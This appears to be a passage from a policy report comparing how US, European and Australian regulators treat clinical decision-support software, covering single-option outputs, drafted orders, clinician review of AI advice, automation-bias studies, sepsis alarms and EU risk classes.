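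Some of the evidence favours this second view. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that longer quotations would supply much of the missing support. Training can also help. In the *MedAgent-R1* comparison, physicians found unsupported claims in 29.9% of the sample from a version trained only to reach correct answers, and in 5.2% of the sample from the full version. The sample deliberately included extra suspicious claims, so the rates are not typical, but the difference is large. Unsupported sentences therefore seem to be partly a defect that makers can reduce.

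Visible sources are much less helpful for checking synthesized claims. *Evidotes* (2026) describes a system that uses quotations from its sources to answer concerns people have after reading others' health posts online. A doctor judged that individual quotations directly supported 43 of 50 claims. Of the remaining seven, five combined information from several sources. A reader could look up every source for such a claim without finding it stated, and so has to repeat the reasoning to check it, for example by deciding whether two studies of different patients justify one conclusion.

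Sources also cannot show what an answer leaves out. In Agnoli and colleagues' study, 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost were for missing content and 11% were for stated errors. A list of articles is also incomplete, but its readers know they have more to read, while nothing in a finished paragraph shows them that. Agnoli and colleagues note that people rarely check an overview against its sources. Doctors may check more often, though in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, American and Dutch doctors described relying partly on their own knowledge and gut feeling.

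When a tool summarizes one document, the main problem is that readers lose sight of the source, and the tool can largely solve this by showing the original. Generation itself matters in a synthesis, because the software writes a new conclusion. Human reviewers also draw new conclusions, but an editor and other specialists usually examine them before doctors see them.

### A ranked list with no generated word

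Suppose a program reads a patient's age, sex and diagnosis of depression, searches a database of clinical trials, and lists the approved drugs from most to least promising. The screen shows only drug names and the titles of published studies, so the program has not written any sentences of its own.

The FDA describes a program much like this and treats it as a device because the software does not provide the full study reports or show which studies best match the patient. The similar program that ranks chemotherapy drugs can stay outside regulation because it gives the doctor this information. Neither result depends on whether the software generates text. In Europe, the depression program is a device because it recommends treatment for an individual patient. In Australia, it needs an entry in the register if AI produces the ranking.

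If the program ignored the patient and listed articles about antidepressants by relevance, it would probably count as a reference tool in all three places, but the order would still influence what the doctor read. Agnoli and colleagues compared the sources behind Google's overviews with the top five ordinary search results for the same questions. The overviews cited only 44.4% of those results. They relied more on commercial health publishers and less on universities, hospitals and government agencies, and their sources scored slightly lower on four of six measures of credibility. The two selection methods would have given readers different evidence even if the overviews had contained only links.

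A rule that applied only to generated text would therefore miss the depression program, although its first-place drug is a clear suggestion about treatment.

### A summary that quotes everything it uses

A tool could answer the question about aspirin in pregnancy with a short summary and attach an exact quotation to every sentence, as Zhang and colleagues told their models to do. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be counselled about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting at 12 weeks of pregnancy, to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation confirmed the drug, the dose and the purpose but did not mention 12 weeks. The starting date may well be correct, but a busy doctor who sees a genuine quotation with the right dose could easily assume that it covers the date too.

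In the United States, the quotations would help the maker show that a doctor can review the basis for the advice, and the summary could stay outside device regulation if it met the other criteria. In Europe, the quotations would make little difference, because the sentence about what "she" should do concerns an individual patient and would make the tool a device. A summary of the guideline for pregnant women in general would be closer to the generic treatment pathways that the MDCG excludes. In Australia, quoting would not restore the exemption for a tool that uses AI.

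A maker can easily check whether quotations are genuine by using ordinary software to compare them with the source. Zhang and colleagues found that only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched, even allowing for small differences in formatting. In *Evidotes*, 77.3% of the quotations were direct matches and another 19.5% were close paraphrases, which a reader could mistake for the original wording. Deciding whether a genuine quotation supports the whole sentence is harder and requires a person or another model.

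The maker could go further and remove the generated sentences, keeping just the quotations. The tool would then only extract text, which would eliminate the unsupported starting date, but it could still show the recommendation without the sentence that limits it to women at high risk.

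## Offering options and naming a course of action

A tool that quotes a guideline on aspirin in pregnancy can stop at the quotation, or it can go on to tell the doctor to prescribe 81 mg a day. *Actionability* is how close an output comes to being a medical action. For a patient with newly diagnosed high blood pressure, software could produce any of the following:

1. Information, such as a page on the main types of blood-pressure drug.
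2. A list of options, showing the drugs that suit this patient.
3. A ranked list, with the most suitable drug first.
4. One named option, such as "consider amlodipine".
5. A drafted order, which is a completed prescription waiting for the doctor's signature.
6. A placed order, which the software sends to the pharmacy itself.

The doctor has less to decide as the software does more. A doctor who reads a list of options still has to choose one. A doctor who receives a drafted prescription only has to sign or refuse it. If the software has already sent the prescription, the doctor has to notice a mistake in time to cancel it.

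Whether a tool names a single course of action is separate from whether it tailors its output to the patient. A handbook can name one first-choice drug for everyone with a disease, while a program can read a patient's whole record and return ten options.

### Lists and directives under the third criterion

The FDA takes the "recommendations" in the third criterion to mean information and options that influence a decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgement. Lists and ranked lists meet this criterion, so software may list cholesterol-lowering drugs that suit a patient's test results or rank the treatments for a patient's glaucoma. Software does not meet it if it gives a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive".

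At a webinar in October 2022, FDA officials said that when software gives a single answer, professionals are more likely to accept it without considering other information. A participant whose software suggested drugs, procedures and braces for one pattern of pain asked whether a program's options had to be of the same kind. An official replied that he seemed to be on the right track.

Some of the FDA's examples pass the criterion even though they suggest only one action. One alert flags a test as a duplicate of an earlier one and advises cancelling it. Another reminds a doctor to order a routine blood test for a diabetic patient. The FDA doesn't reconcile these examples with its rule against directives. Perhaps it tolerates them because they apply a routine that clinicians already follow rather than choosing a treatment.

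### The petition against the 2022 guidance

The FDA's September 2022 guidance classed software as a device if it gave "a single, specific, selected output or solution" instead of a list, according to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026). Software that gave a risk score for a specific disease was also a device. In one example from the 2022 webinar, a program used a patient's diagnosis and biopsy results to name one approved chemotherapy drug. It met the first two criteria but was a device because it named a specific treatment.

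Where guidelines recommend only one treatment, a maker that wanted to stay outside device regulation might have had to show doctors a second option that no guideline supported. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics complained that developers had to build in "artificial choice".

On 6 February 2023, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition asked the FDA to withdraw the guidance and propose a new version. The group includes software developers, clinical societies, patient advocates, health care providers and insurers, according to Fox, in *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance*. It wanted the FDA to confirm that unregulated software could recommend a single diagnosis or treatment pathway, and it made several legal arguments:

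- The Cures Act does not require software to offer more than one recommendation, an argument that the insurer Medmarc summarises in Medmarc's *FDA Stands Its Ground on CDS Guidance*.
- Congress had already given the FDA a procedure for extending its oversight if it found a problem, and the agency was bypassing it.
- The FDA had not given the public adequate notice or a proper chance to comment.

The coalition added that the FDA's own records showed no public health problem to solve.

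Some companies objected, but MedTech Dive reported that Bayesian Health, which makes software for detecting sepsis, and the Mayo Clinic, which was developing algorithms to find heart conditions in heart tracings, welcomed the clarity. Both had less to gain from a looser rule on single answers, because sepsis alarms and software that reads heart tracings fail other criteria too. The Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024) includes a question about whether developers whose tools turned out to be devices would have to follow every device rule and pay FDA user fees.

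The FDA denied the petition on 17 January 2025. According to *The Biden Administration's Swan Song on Digital Health* (2025), an alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, the agency relied on the plural "recommendations" in the statute and said that its reading gave meaning to every word Congress chose. It also said that innovation is worth nothing without assurance that new devices are safe and effective. On the same day, it denied the free-speech petition from Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida. It said that the output of such software is not protected speech, and that the guidance would survive constitutional review even if it were.

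The argument from the plural is weak. A sign that bans dogs from a park also bans a single dog, and the Dictionary Act, a federal statute on how to read other statutes, treats plural words as including the singular unless the context indicates otherwise. The FDA could point to the fourth criterion, which concerns reliance on "any of such recommendations" and so seems to imply more than one, but that phrase can equally mean each recommendation, however many there are.

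The FDA's practical argument, that people accept single answers too readily, is better. But Congress dealt with over-reliance in the fourth criterion, which requires that the professional be able to review the basis for the advice. Software that names one drug and shows the guideline behind it may meet that requirement more fully than software that lists five drugs without explaining them.

### One "clinically appropriate" option

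On 6 January 2026, less than a year after defending its position, the FDA relaxed it. The agency still holds that software with a single output fails the third criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other three criteria. The FDA gives several examples:

- A program recommends one approved antibiotic on the basis of a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. The policy does not cover a version that also analyses spectroscopy data, which are measurements of how a sample interacts with light, to diagnose the infection.
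- A program drafts a treatment plan, possibly including drugs, for a patient with cognitive impairment, and a professional reviews, revises and finalises it. The policy does not cover a version that also analyses brain scans.
- A program suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results, and shows only one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The policy does not cover software that reaches a definitive diagnosis from images or heart tracings.

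All three programs legally remain devices. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) describes several of the FDA's examples as software that could satisfy the third criterion, but Faruq and Deoras confirmed in March that these examples fail it.

Gonzalez and Newberger did not understand why the FDA had not simply broadened its interpretation of the criterion, although they note that the agency can withdraw its leniency. The FDA may have been reluctant to abandon a reading of the statute that it had defended in writing a year earlier. It also issued the change without first asking for public comment, and Arnold & Porter think opponents might challenge the change in court for that reason.

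Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate". On a strict reading, the policy applies only if accepted medical practice leaves one option. On a loose reading, it applies whenever the software gives one answer and that answer is reasonable.

The FDA's wording fits the strict reading better, but its examples fit the loose one better. Several antibiotics often suit the same infection, and two good doctors could write different plans for the same patient with dementia. Another example assigns patients with chronic low back pain to either conservative treatment or a surgeon, and specialists may well disagree on which is right. When Deoras presented the antibiotic and dementia examples, he assumed that each program had one clinically appropriate output and did not explain how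 a maker would establish this.

The FDA's examples of regulated software do not settle the question either. The 2026 guidance describes 32 device functions, and none of them fails only the third criterion. Those that give professionals a specific answer also analyze images or signals, or support urgent decisions. The chemotherapy program in the 2022 guidance did fail only the third criterion, but the 2026 guidance no longer lists it. Under the new guidance, a program that uses the same kind of data to report that a patient is in the approved population for a chemotherapy drug passes that criterion. To a doctor, that report would differ little from a statement that the drug suits the patient.

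The American rule against directives therefore now restricts little in professional software that handles non-urgent decisions and shows the basis for its recommendations. It could still apply to a program that names one drug when several would do equally well, but the FDA gives no example of such a program.

### What Australia means by a recommendation

Decision-support software is exempt in Australia only if its sole purpose is to provide or support a recommendation. The TGA defines a recommendation as advice to take steps, gather other inputs or follow a course of action. The term can also cover general information about diseases, risks and treatments, but not making or contributing to a diagnosis, or specifying a particular treatment. The subject of the advice therefore matters more than the number of options. For example, the TGA's exempt intensive-care tool can advise on a single question,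 whether a patient may be suitable for a clinical trial.

One exempt program helps a general practitioner assess a sore throat. The doctor enters the patient's age and signs such as fever, cough and swelling. The software calculates the McIsaac score, a published measure of the probability of infection, and recommends treatment pathways. The asthma module for emergency departments is also exempt, although it prepares the drug orders for the clinician to select and sign.

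The TGA does not exempt the module that diagnoses diabetes from blood results, because the module provides a diagnosis. A specialist's ability to adjust the proposed drug plan does not change this.

Doctors diagnose diabetes by comparing blood results with published thresholds, so a specialist could check the module's answer quickly. The sore-throat score is no more transparent, and a probability of infection arguably contributes to a diagnosis, which the TGA's definition excludes. The TGA probably treats them differently because the score leaves the doctor to name the disease. A maker might therefore regain the exemption by having the module report that the results exceed the published threshold for diabetes and list the usual treatments, which would tell the specialist almost the same thing.

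The table assumes software for doctors that handles non-urgent decisions, uses published rules without AI and explains its reasoning.

| Output | US third criterion | Australian exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Meets it | Usually not needed, because the software is not a device |
| List of options | Meets it | Available |
| Ranked list | Meets it | Probably available if the ranking follows a published guideline |
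| One named option | Fails, but the FDA does not enforce the rules if it is the only clinically appropriate option | Not available if the option is a diagnosis or a particular treatment |
| Drafted order | Meets it if the clinician chooses among several | Available if the clinician chooses among several and signs |
| Placed order | Fails | Not available |

In Europe, the number of options software offers does not decide whether it is a device. That number is not a criterion in any of the MDCG's five steps. The program that ranks chemotherapy for patients with a BRCA mutation would still be a device if it named one drug or listed them all in alphabetical order, because it would still select treatments for an individual patient.

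### Lists that amount to one answer

The American distinction between a list and a directive is hard to apply when a list has only one item. Suppose a program lists the cholesterol drugs that suit each patient, and only one drug suits a patient with several allergies. The display is still a list, but the FDA's diagnosis example suggests that a list format is not enough to meet the third criterion. The program in that example sometimes shows several diagnoses and sometimes one, and Deoras said it failed that criterion.

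Taken literally, this affects many ordinary tools, because almost any filter will leave a single option for some patients. A maker that wants to be sure of the statutory exclusion would always have to list at least two. The easiest way is to add a weaker option, which brings back the artificial choice that critics disliked. The extra option can sometimes be useful, though, since "no drug treatment for now" or "refer to a specialist" is often a real alternative.

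A ranked list can also direct the doctor while formally offering a choice. If software reads a typed description of a rash and returns "psoriasis 97%, eczema 2%, fungal infection 1%", few doctors would treat the result as a choice among three diagnoses, even though the FDA accepts ranked lists. The ban on software intended to direct the professional's judgement might apply, but the FDA has not said how it would treat probabilities attached to a list. It does treat a single risk score as failing the third criterion, and tolerates it only under the new policy, so it would be odd if displaying three scores met the criterion.

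The two unlikely diagnoses still have some value. If the 97% is accurate, three in a hundred such patients have something else, and the doctor can use the list to decide what to consider if the treatment fails. If the 97% is too high, more patients have something else, and the precise figure makes the doctor less likely to suspect an error. The maker can check the software's probabilities by comparing them with patients' eventual diagnoses. The third criterion does not require this, although the FDA recommends under the fourth that makers describe their validation studies.

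In the FDA's diagnosis example, the software omits alternatives that are "highly improbable". The FDA does not say how improbable they must be or who decides. If the software calculates the probabilities, its confidence determines whether it shows a single answer and needs the lenient policy. An overconfident program would omit too many alternatives, and the doctor reviewing its answer would not see them.

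The maker could instead fix the conditions in advance, for example by showing a single diagnosis only if published criteria exclude the others, so that outsiders could check the rule. That approach suits a program built from guidelines better than a language model, whose maker cannot foresee every case. Either kind of program could also show the rejected diagnoses and the reason for rejecting each. The output would then be a ranked list again, and the maker would not need the policy.

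### Software that drafts or places orders

A drafted order contains the same advice as a named option, but accepting it takes less effort than replacing it. American and Australian regulators nevertheless allow some drafts. The FDA accepts *order sets*, groups of standard orders for a common situation such as admission to critical care, if the professional chooses from them. The TGA exempts a tool that assesses a patient's risk of blood clots and lists preventive treatments, including drugs. The clinician then selects a treatment and signs the order. A proprietary sepsis tool that also prepares antibiotic orders for signature is not exempt, but only because it monitors patients and does not show its reasoning.

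These examples are more lenient than *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice*, which says a system's regulatory status changes when it proposes orders that a hospital could carry out. In the United States, a program that drafts just one order should logically be treated like one that names a single drug, and so depend on the FDA's enforcement policy.

Covington notes that the FDA's guidance does not address AI-generated prescription renewals. Renewals can look like clerical work because a doctor has already chosen the drug, but they still require someone to decide that the patient needs it, that the dose is right, and that no new illness or medicine makes it unsafe. Software that checks these things and prepares the renewal for signature is making a recommendation, and if it issues the renewal without a signature, it is making the decision.

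Software that places its own orders no longer fits the third criterion. The statute covers recommendations to a health care professional, and an order sent straight to a pharmacy or laboratory is not a recommendation that someone can reject first. The FDA's guidance has no example of this, so this conclusion is based on the criterion's wording. In Australia, exempt software must not make the decision itself. Transmitting orders that doctors have chosen, as ordinary hospital systems do, does not raise this problem.

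Some designs fall between a draft and a placed order. Suppose software sends a prescription after ten minutes unless the doctor cancels it. The FDA's 1987 draft policy might have exempted this software because the doctor had a chance to step in. Under the Cures Act, the design is closer to a placed order, because the prescription goes out even if the doctor never reads it. A button that signs forty drafts at once raises a similar problem, although the doctor must press it. If the maker advertises the button as a way to save reading time, regulators could treat that as evidence that the maker does not expect doctors to judge each order.

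A hospital can also approve a rule in advance, such as a yearly kidney test for everyone taking a certain drug, and let software order the tests. Clinicians have then decided for the whole group, and the software only identifies its members. That defence fails if a model predicts which patients need the test, because no clinician has approved the choice of patients.

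## Whether the clinician can check the answer

A doctor's signature on a drafted prescription protects the patient only if the doctor can tell whether the prescription is right. The fourth American criterion addresses this by requiring that the maker intend the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation. Because the criterion depends on the maker's intent, software can meet it even if doctors rarely do that review.

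### What the software should disclose

The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling disclose four kinds of information, although a maker may find another way to make review possible. In one of the agency's examples of what it expects, a program uses a patient's diagnosis, laboratory results and demographics to list treatment options for end-stage kidney failure. In another, a program reads a patient's record and latest mammogram report, then lists follow-up options.

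| Information | Kidney-failure program (passes) | Mammography program (fails) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, users and patients | States all three | States all three |
| Inputs | Identifies the data it uses and the quality they need | Does not make clear what it takes from the record or the radiologist's report |
| Method and validation | Explains the method in plain language and names the guidelines, which describe the studies behind them | Reports training on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but not whether the test cases were separate or how cases varied by site, breast density or ethnicity |
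| This patient | Shows how the patient's data match the guideline's criteria and flags missing data | Does not show which variables most influenced the advice |

Both programs offer a list of options and serve professionals who have time to think, so their regulatory status depends on the difference in what they disclose. The program that ranks depression treatments from clinical trials fails for narrower reasons. It tells the doctor which patient data it uses but leaves out the full study reports, the closest matches, and the warnings and contraindications on the drugs' labels.

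The FDA accepts machine learning as a method and does not ask makers to publish their code. Proprietary software should give the same plain-language background as any other. A model whose inner workings nobody can follow could therefore pass, as long as the doctor learns what data it used, how well it performed in tests and which facts about the patient mattered most. For a complex model, the hardest of these to supply is which patient facts mattered most.

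Much of this information can go in the labelling, which a doctor may read once or never. The FDA warns against overloading users and suggests putting the most useful information first, with more detail available on request. It says developers may sometimes need to test whether users can follow the explanation, but none of its examples includes such a test.

### Australia's stricter reading

Australia's third exemption criterion requires only that the maker not intend the software to replace a professional's clinical judgement. It does not mention explanations, but the TGA derives a transparency rule from it, because the TGA counts verifying the accuracy and source of information as part of clinical judgement. On this view, software that prevents a doctor from verifying its advice replaces part of that judgement.

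Exempt software must cite the logic, guidelines or evidence behind every recommendation, and the professional must be able to verify the recommendation easily. It cannot use proprietary analysis or AI to generate recommendations, or provide information available only through the software. The TGA describes a computerised flowchart that follows a published guideline as a "glass box". It calls software a "black box" if users can see only its inputs and outputs. Black-box software is not exempt, even if it doesn't use machine learning.

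The American kidney-failure program could probably meet this standard if its guidelines are public. The FDA's example of a program that ranks chemotherapy drugs probably could not, even though it explains its ranking, because the ranking comes from the maker's own analysis of a database.

The TGA's ban on AI also covers software that isn't opaque. Suppose a machine-learning program analyzes thousands of patient records and produces a six-question decision tree that a doctor can follow in full. The TGA would accept the same tree if a committee had published it as a guideline, but its guidance seems to exclude the machine-learned version. If the maker published the tree and wrote it into ordinary software, that software would arguably no longer use AI to generate recommendations, but the TGA doesn't discuss this case.

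A blanket ban has a practical advantage because suppliers judge for themselves whether their products are exempt, and they can tell more reliably whether a product uses AI than whether doctors will find it transparent.

None of the five European qualification steps asks whether the user can check the output.

### Decisions with no time to check

An explanation does not help a doctor who has no time to read it. The FDA therefore holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion, however well it explains its recommendations. The FDA also cites *automation bias*, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, which it says grows under time pressure. It supports that claim with a single paper from a 2004 aerospace conference.

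The FDA stopped counting urgency under the third criterion in 2026, but this makes little difference to urgent tools because they still fail the fourth criterion. For the same reason, they don't benefit from the new leniency towards software that names a single option.

The leniency covers the program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, but not a version that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA also tolerates software that assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to either conservative care or a surgeon, but not software that recommends care for acute back pain after an injury, when the patient may need immediate treatment. Faruq and Deoras confirmed that both urgent versions fail the fourth criterion.

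The FDA does not say how soon a decision must be made to count as urgent. It treats predicting hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings as urgent, but does not state what period the prediction covers.

It also seems to judge urgency by the patient's condition, regardless of how busy the doctor is. One program that can stay outside regulation warns a doctor who prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, that the patient's potassium is low. The doctor may look at this warning for only a few seconds, but that is long enough to confirm a potassium level. But a family doctor with a full waiting room may not have time to review why a program chose surgery for a patient with chronic back pain. A better test would compare the time needed to check the answer with the time the doctor is likely to have.

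### Sepsis alarms

The rule on urgency is most contentious for software that detects sepsis early. Each year at least 350,000 American adults who develop sepsis die in hospital, and every hour of delay in treatment can reduce survival by 8%, according to *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

The FDA and the TGA each give an example of a sepsis alarm that is subject to full device regulation. The TGA's example would not qualify for the exemption even if its maker published the logic behind the alerts, because the tool would still monitor patients.

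Hospitals nevertheless adopted many of these tools without FDA review, according to MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health’s Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026). Epic, an electronic health records company, makes the best-known one, which more than half of US hospitals use, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Epic's tool had no FDA clearance when MedTech Dive covered the 2022 guidance. One expert told the outlet that people had been unsure whether a tool that predicts sepsis counted as a device, as one that diagnoses it would.

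The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an outside test of Epic's model. When the model raised an alert, the patient had a 12% chance of having sepsis during the rest of the hospital stay. A later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals examined why the model's performance varied between hospitals. Because of this variation, disclosing the model's average accuracy won't tell doctors how well it works in their own hospital.

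The FDA has since authorised at least two sepsis products as devices. In April 2024 it authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, which calculates a patient's risk once, after a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture. On 30 April 2026 it cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis flag, which monitors adult patients continuously from when they arrive at hospital, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. The FDA had received that application almost fourteen months earlier, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026).

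Bayesian Health tested its product on 7,732 encounters at four hospitals, according to clearance documents reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics (2026). The software flagged 79.4% of the encounters in which reviewers found sepsis and left 89.5% of the others unflagged. Only 11.7% of the flags were correct, because sepsis was present in about 3% of cases.

That figure is close to the 12% that researchers criticised in Epic's model. The two are not directly comparable, because they depend on how common sepsis is and how each study counts alerts. Still, FDA clearance means that the maker has measured how often an alert is right and the agency has reviewed the result, not that an alert is usually right.

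Bayesian Health's product has some of the features the fourth criterion calls for. It lists clinical factors that may have contributed to a flag, and the FDA defines this type of device as an aid to assessing sepsis, not as the sole determining factor. The product is still a device partly because doctors must act quickly.

Automation bias, in the sense of believing every alert, is a weak argument for that result because doctors soon learn that most flags are false. Many trainees find sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful, according to *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*. The bigger danger may be that staff ignore a correct flag or feel reassured when no flag appears. The software missed about a fifth of sepsis cases in the validation study, and a nurse who relies on it may watch those patients less closely.

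A clinician at the bedside can't discover that rate of missed cases by reading an explanation, because measuring it takes a study of thousands of patients. This is a stronger reason for device review than clinicians' lack of time. But review may also delay useful products. CIDRAP cites a 2022 study of Bayesian Health's system in which patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on its alerts. Those patients may have differed in other ways from patients whose alerts went unanswered, but if the benefit is real, each month of delay could mean avoidable deaths.

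### Do doctors check when they can?

The fourth criterion rests on the assumption that doctors who can see the basis for advice will notice when it is wrong. Mammography is a demanding test of this assumption because the radiologist has the image and does not need the software's explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested grade on a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and the radiologists believed the grades came from a new AI product. The first ten grades were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

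Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the system's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped, but even experts accepted advice that the image contradicted. The experiment may exaggerate the problem in practice, because the researchers first established the system's credibility and then made nearly a third of its suggestions wrong.

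Training in AI does not seem to solve the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult or ignore GPT-4o. The researchers randomly gave one group error-free suggestions and the other suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants consulted the model, and the group that received flawed advice performed significantly worse. The trial compared good advice with bad, so it does not show how either group would have done without AI.

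*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the situation the FDA has in mind, in which doctors see the sources behind an answer. The researchers built a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions. After answering each one alone, they saw the system's answer and its sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and then kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

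The table covers the cases in which either the physician or the system, but not both, was right at first.

| Situation | Physician found no supporting source | Physician found at least one |
|---|---|---|
| System right, physician wrong: physician ended with the right answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| System wrong, physician right: physician kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

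Checking the sources clearly helped in the first situation. It also protected physicians from wrong answers when they found the sources unconvincing. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians changed 15 of 23 correct answers to the wrong one. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without establishing that the answer is correct, and the physicians did not reliably notice when this was the case. Such passages are probably common, since many current systems cite sources that support only part of a claim.

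The second row contains only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not control which sources looked convincing, so the questions with persuasive but misleading sources may have been harder. They asked the physicians not to consult anything else, whereas a doctor with doubts in a clinic could open another reference. But the study required the physicians to assess every source before deciding, which few commercial products require. If doctors make this mistake while checking carefully, they may make it more often when busy.

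Other studies disagree about how readily clinicians defer. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted these less on average than the correct ones. It contrasts this result with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice. The dermatologists were specialists classifying images in their own field, which may explain the difference.

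*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reviews evidence that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. That finding somewhat supports the TGA's preference for simple, published rules, because a doctor can check a sore-throat score far more easily than an explanation of a model's output that involves a hundred variables.

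A more radical objection is that checking may not improve the result at all. Medical Economics reports that an August 2026 essay in JAMA argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms humans, it also outperforms humans and AI working together. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians using the system were no more accurate than the system alone. However, the study used exam-style questions that contained all the relevant facts. A doctor in a clinic may know something that nobody has entered into the software, such as that the patient stopped taking a drug last week.

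### When a language model gives its reasons

A flowchart's explanation is the calculation that produced its recommendation. If the explanation for recommending an antibiotic is that the patient's score was four, then that score led to the recommendation. A language model generates its explanation as further text, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the answer. Retrieval does not remove this problem, because an answer may not reflect the retrieved sources even when it cites relevant ones, as Chanda and colleagues note.

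Suppose a model recommends the blood thinner apixaban for a patient with atrial fibrillation, explaining that the drug depends less on the kidneys than the alternatives. The doctor checks this and finds it true and relevant. The model may still have chosen apixaban mainly because its training text recommends the drug so often. That does not matter for this patient, but the same tendency could lead the model to recommend apixaban for a patient with a mechanical heart valve, for whom it is the wrong drug. The doctor could not have predicted that error from the sound explanation in the first case.

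The word "basis" in the American statute could mean either the evidence that justifies a recommendation or the process that produced it. A doctor deciding whether to follow a recommendation needs the evidence, which a language model can supply by citing its sources properly. To judge when the software is likely to fail, the doctor needs to know about the process, and a model's own account is poor evidence of that. Test results are more useful for predicting failures, which may be why the FDA asks makers to describe their validation studies as well as the software's logic. The agency does not say whether a model's own explanation counts as the basis for its advice.

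### Textbooks that nobody checks

Developers can fairly reply that doctors routinely rely on information they haven't checked. A doctor who looks up a dose in a handbook rarely reads the trials behind it, and no regulator treats the handbook as a medical device. If doctors can use a handbook without checking it, it seems arbitrary to regulate software because they might not check its answers.

A reference book is easier to trust partly because other people have already checked it. Besides its editors, thousands of doctors read the same page, so someone is likely to notice and report a wrong dose. A recommendation that software writes for one patient may have only one reader, with nobody else to check it.

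A software maker can run its product on thousands of past cases and count the errors, which a publisher cannot easily do with a handbook. By showing that the product is reliable, the maker could earn the kind of trust doctors place in a handbook, so that they need not verify each answer. This is a reason to test software before doctors depend on it, which is much of what device regulation requires, and not a reason to exempt software because a doctor could, in principle, have checked its answers.

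## How serious a wrong answer could be

In the United States, the risk of harm from a wrong answer affects both whether software is a medical device and how strictly regulators control it, while in Europe it affects only the level of control.

In the United States, decision support that meets all four criteria is still a device if it fits Class III. That class covers products that lighter controls would not make safe and that support life, are of substantial importance in preventing impairment of health, or pose a potentially unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

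Other software that meets the criteria becomes a device only if the health secretary issues an order, a power that the FDA describes in a footnote to its guidance. The secretary must publish a proposed order with the evidence that serious harm is reasonably likely, and must allow at least 30 days for comment. The Act lists what to weigh:

- how likely and how severe the harm would be if the software failed;
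- how far the maker intends the software to support a professional's judgement;
- whether the professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the advice;
- who uses the software, and where.

This arrangement gives makers a fairly predictable starting point and puts the burden of proof on the government. Its weakness is that the best evidence of serious harm is often harm that has already happened.

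A different advantage of the European approach is that makers cannot escape regulation by arguing that their products are harmless, and officials can decide whether the rules apply without first predicting how much damage a program could do. The severity of a possible error would also be a poor way to separate recommenders from reference tools, because a misprinted dose in a textbook can kill a patient.

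If the test for whether software is regulated ignores harm, trivial software falls under the same law as dangerous software. Risk classes then have to separate the two, which works only if low-risk products can qualify for the lowest class.

### The three parts of Rule 11

The Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers certify Class I software themselves, while higher classes need a notified body. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from a trade association for medical imaging and health IT companies, adds that the class also determines how often the notified body samples the maker's technical documents and the maker must report to the authorities. Class III devices usually also need a clinical investigation.

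Rule 11 assigns software to these classes in three parts:

1. Software that provides "information which is used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes" is in Class IIa. It rises to Class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to Class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration.
2. Software that monitors processes in the body is in Class IIa. It rises to Class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
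3. All other software is in Class I.

The first part covers almost all medical software, because such software usually affects patients by giving somebody information. The MDCG considers the phrase a very general description of how all medical device software works, and applies it even to programs that only estimate the risk of a future disease.

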